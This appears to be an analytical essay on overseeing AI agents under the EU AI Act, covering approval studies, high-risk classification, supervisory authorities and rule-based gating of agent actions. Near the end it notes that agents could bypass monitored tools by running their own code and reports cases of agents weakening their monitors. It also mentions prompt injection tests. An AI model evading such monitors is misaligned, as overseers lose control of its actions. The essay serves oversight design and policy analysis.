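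The automated check also faces deliberate attacks. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on. But Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against the current models might do better. Simon Willison, a software developer who worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, responded that he "would love to believe" Anthropic has solved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

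### Approving less and watching more

People who approve fewer steps may still be supervising the agent. In Anthropic's February study, newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

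Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. A beginner approves each step and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches what it does and steps in when something looks wrong. In the terms used earlier, the user moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

The interpretation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish that the experienced users were catching dangerous mistakes. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. Even experienced users didn't interrupt about 91% of runs, and nobody may have been watching some of those.

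Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Plans appear rarely, are written in words the user understands, and come before any work has been done. Many of the rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that people read plans. For the Lisbon trip, a maker would probably get better oversight from two well-designed questions, about the plan and the payment, than from thirty about individual clicks.

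Requests for approval might be manageable if agents asked only before actions that users can't undo. Among almost a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls would have to ask about four times. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the calls and some came from simulations. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result and restore an earlier version. An agent that pays bills would have to ask more often.

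Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action an AI agent takes. The company would benefit if lawmakers agreed, but its evidence supports the conclusion. Deciding what the law should require instead is harder.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

A booking or office agent is rarely a safety component of a product, so the product route in Article 6(1) of the AI Act seldom applies. An agent is more likely to be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

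*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by what they do, because most have a similar design. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules, but it can become high-risk if a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions. Processing invoices does not make an accounting agent high-risk, but judging whether a person is creditworthy does.

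The high-risk list is narrower than its headings suggest. For example, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that a system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their accounts isn't high-risk as long as its maker doesn't intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances. The Lisbon booking agent isn't on the list, regardless of how much it spends.

A provider can't take a hiring agent out of the high-risk class by adding an approval button. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, and that human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that classification. Otherwise, a provider could escape the duty to make human review meaningful by adding an approval step that a recruiter clicks through in two seconds.

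Human involvement can indirectly affect whether a system counts as high-risk, through the exemptions in Article 6(3). These cover systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. They don't apply to systems that profile people. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission reads the exemptions narrowly and treats the list as complete. An agent that converts CVs to one format might qualify, but one that sorts them by suitability would not.

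### General-purpose assistants

Most of these rules depend on the system's intended purpose. That purpose is easy to identify for a hiring agent, but much harder for an office assistant that can write a poem, plan a trip or rank job applicants, depending on what the user types.

Under Article 3(12), the provider defines the intended purpose, and the European Commission's draft applies this strictly to general-purpose systems. If the provider presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the assistant as high-risk. A sentence in the terms of service that forbids hiring decisions is not enough if the advertising shows a manager using the assistant to choose candidates. The exclusion has to be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes.

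The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT decides what to use it for, and therefore defines its intended purpose. This fits how people use such tools, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. It would also let a company advertise an assistant for every purpose without taking responsibility for any of them.

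The Commission's approach has its own weakness, because a provider can exclude hiring everywhere in its materials while leaving the assistant able to rank applicants. An employer that still uses it this way may legally become the provider, because Article 25 transfers that role to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The employer would then have to show that people can effectively oversee an agent it didn't build.

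Normally the original provider must help by supplying documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the amended Article 25 lifts this duty if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use. The exclusion that keeps the assistant out of the high-risk class can therefore leave the employer without the provider's help. It is also unclear whether one employee who pastes in some CVs has changed the system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

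### Several agents working together

A company could also try to split a high-risk task among agents that each look like a clerical tool. One might extract qualifications from CVs, another might compare them with the job description, and a third might draft invitations and rejections. Together, they would largely decide who gets an interview.

The draft guidelines treat such a combination as a single system if the parts together serve a high-risk purpose. The European Commission explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. An exemption for one part doesn't apply if the whole arrangement influences key aspects of the decision. A part can stay outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't materially influence how anyone assesses an individual case. A calendar agent that books a room after a recruiter has chosen the candidates would probably pass this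 test.

This is the right approach for oversight, because a recruiter who checks only the final draft can't see that an earlier agent overlooked a qualification. It works best when one company has designed the whole chain. If an employer connects agents from three suppliers, it may be that none of them intended the combined use, and the employer may again be the provider.

### Which authority supervises

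National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products, generally enforce the rules for high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models that most agents run on.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the new Article 75a makes the Office the supervisor of an AI system when the same company develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Office would therefore supervise an assistant that Google builds on its own Gemini model. If a recruitment firm builds a hiring agent on a model it rents from Google, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model.

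The division makes sense for a large company's own assistant, because 27 authorities don't each have to learn how the same model works. Oversight is harder when the model is rented. If the hiring agent starts to reject good applicants, the cause may lie in the model, the recruitment firm's instructions or a tool the agent uses, and two authorities may each have only part of the evidence. The AI Office also still needs national authorities for coercive measures on their territory.

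### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the human oversight rule in Article 14 is a poor fit for high-risk agents. They say the abilities it lists for overseers "(naively) assume" that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

The objection about real-time oversight is strong, because an agent that makes ten tool calls a minute makes 450 in a 45-minute run, and several agents may be working at once. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a company building an agent on someone else's model may not know enough about it to explain the agent's behaviour to the overseer.

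They object that someone must specify the trigger for an automatic emergency stop beforehand, which is difficult when an agent faces new situations. They add that restoring an earlier state works for a file but not for a sent email. A hiring agent that has sent 300 mistaken rejections can send apologies, but some of those applicants may already have taken other jobs.

They also argue that deployers have no clear duty to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. VDE's summary of the Act says deployers do have this duty. This matters for agents because so much depends on how the employer sets them up.

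The wording of Article 14 is more flexible than this criticism suggests. It mentions overriding an output as well as reversing one, so being able to block the rejections before they go out could be enough. But Article 14 doesn't specify what would be enough, and because the standard is missing, the question remains open for providers.

Nannini and colleagues reply that the Act covers agents in principle. The Act's definition of AI includes both agents that ask before every action and agents that never ask. They argue that lawmakers deliberately regulated systems and their uses instead of particular designs, so that the law would not need rewriting for each new design. They say the provider's main task is to list everything the agent can do, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it can affect.

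Yet they also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. Both papers accept that some agents don't fit the rules, but Gardhouse and colleagues see this mainly as a fault in the law, while Nannini and colleagues see it as a fault in the agent. The second view is more convincing for hiring or credit. If nobody can follow or correct what an agent does to applicants, there is good reason not to sell it for that purpose. But the law would be at fault if it also blocked agents that people can supervise well by other means, such as setting limits beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards.

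### Rules that send only some actions to a person

Kaptein and colleagues propose that a separate program check each proposed action against the organisation's rules and let it pass, pause it or block it. When it pauses an action, the program could ask a person to review it, along with the relevant earlier steps. They warn that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose", which fits the results of Anthropic's experiment.

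The rules take account of what the agent has already done. An ordinary permission system either lets an agent send emails or doesn't. A rule like those Kaptein and colleagues describe could let the hiring agent email applicants freely, but pause the agent if it has opened medical records during the same task. This addresses the problem in the Lisbon example, where each step looked harmless by itself.

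Each rule gives the proposed action a probability *p* of breaking it. The program combines them as

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

and the organisation decides how high *v* must be before the program pauses or blocks the action. If three rules each give 10%, *v* is about 27%. But if twenty rules each give only 3%, *v* is about 46%, so a long list of minor concerns could stop an action that no single rule would. An organisation that keeps adding rules could end up with as many approval requests as before.

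The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiment on whether it prevents harm. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company building such a system. They acknowledge that the scores in Kyvvu's version reflect how serious a concern is and are not yet probabilities, because nobody has enough records of violations to calibrate them. The idea still seems sound, since even simple rules, such as always asking before a payment, would direct the user's attention to the few actions that need it.

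Oversight through rules also depends on the agent not getting around them. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan their actions to stay below the thresholds, but call this assumption fragile. An agent that can write and run its own code might send an email without using the email tool the program monitors. In 2026, companies reported cases of AI agents weakening the systems that monitored them. The organisation therefore has to enforce its rules on a system the agent has no permission to change, and limit where the agent can run code.
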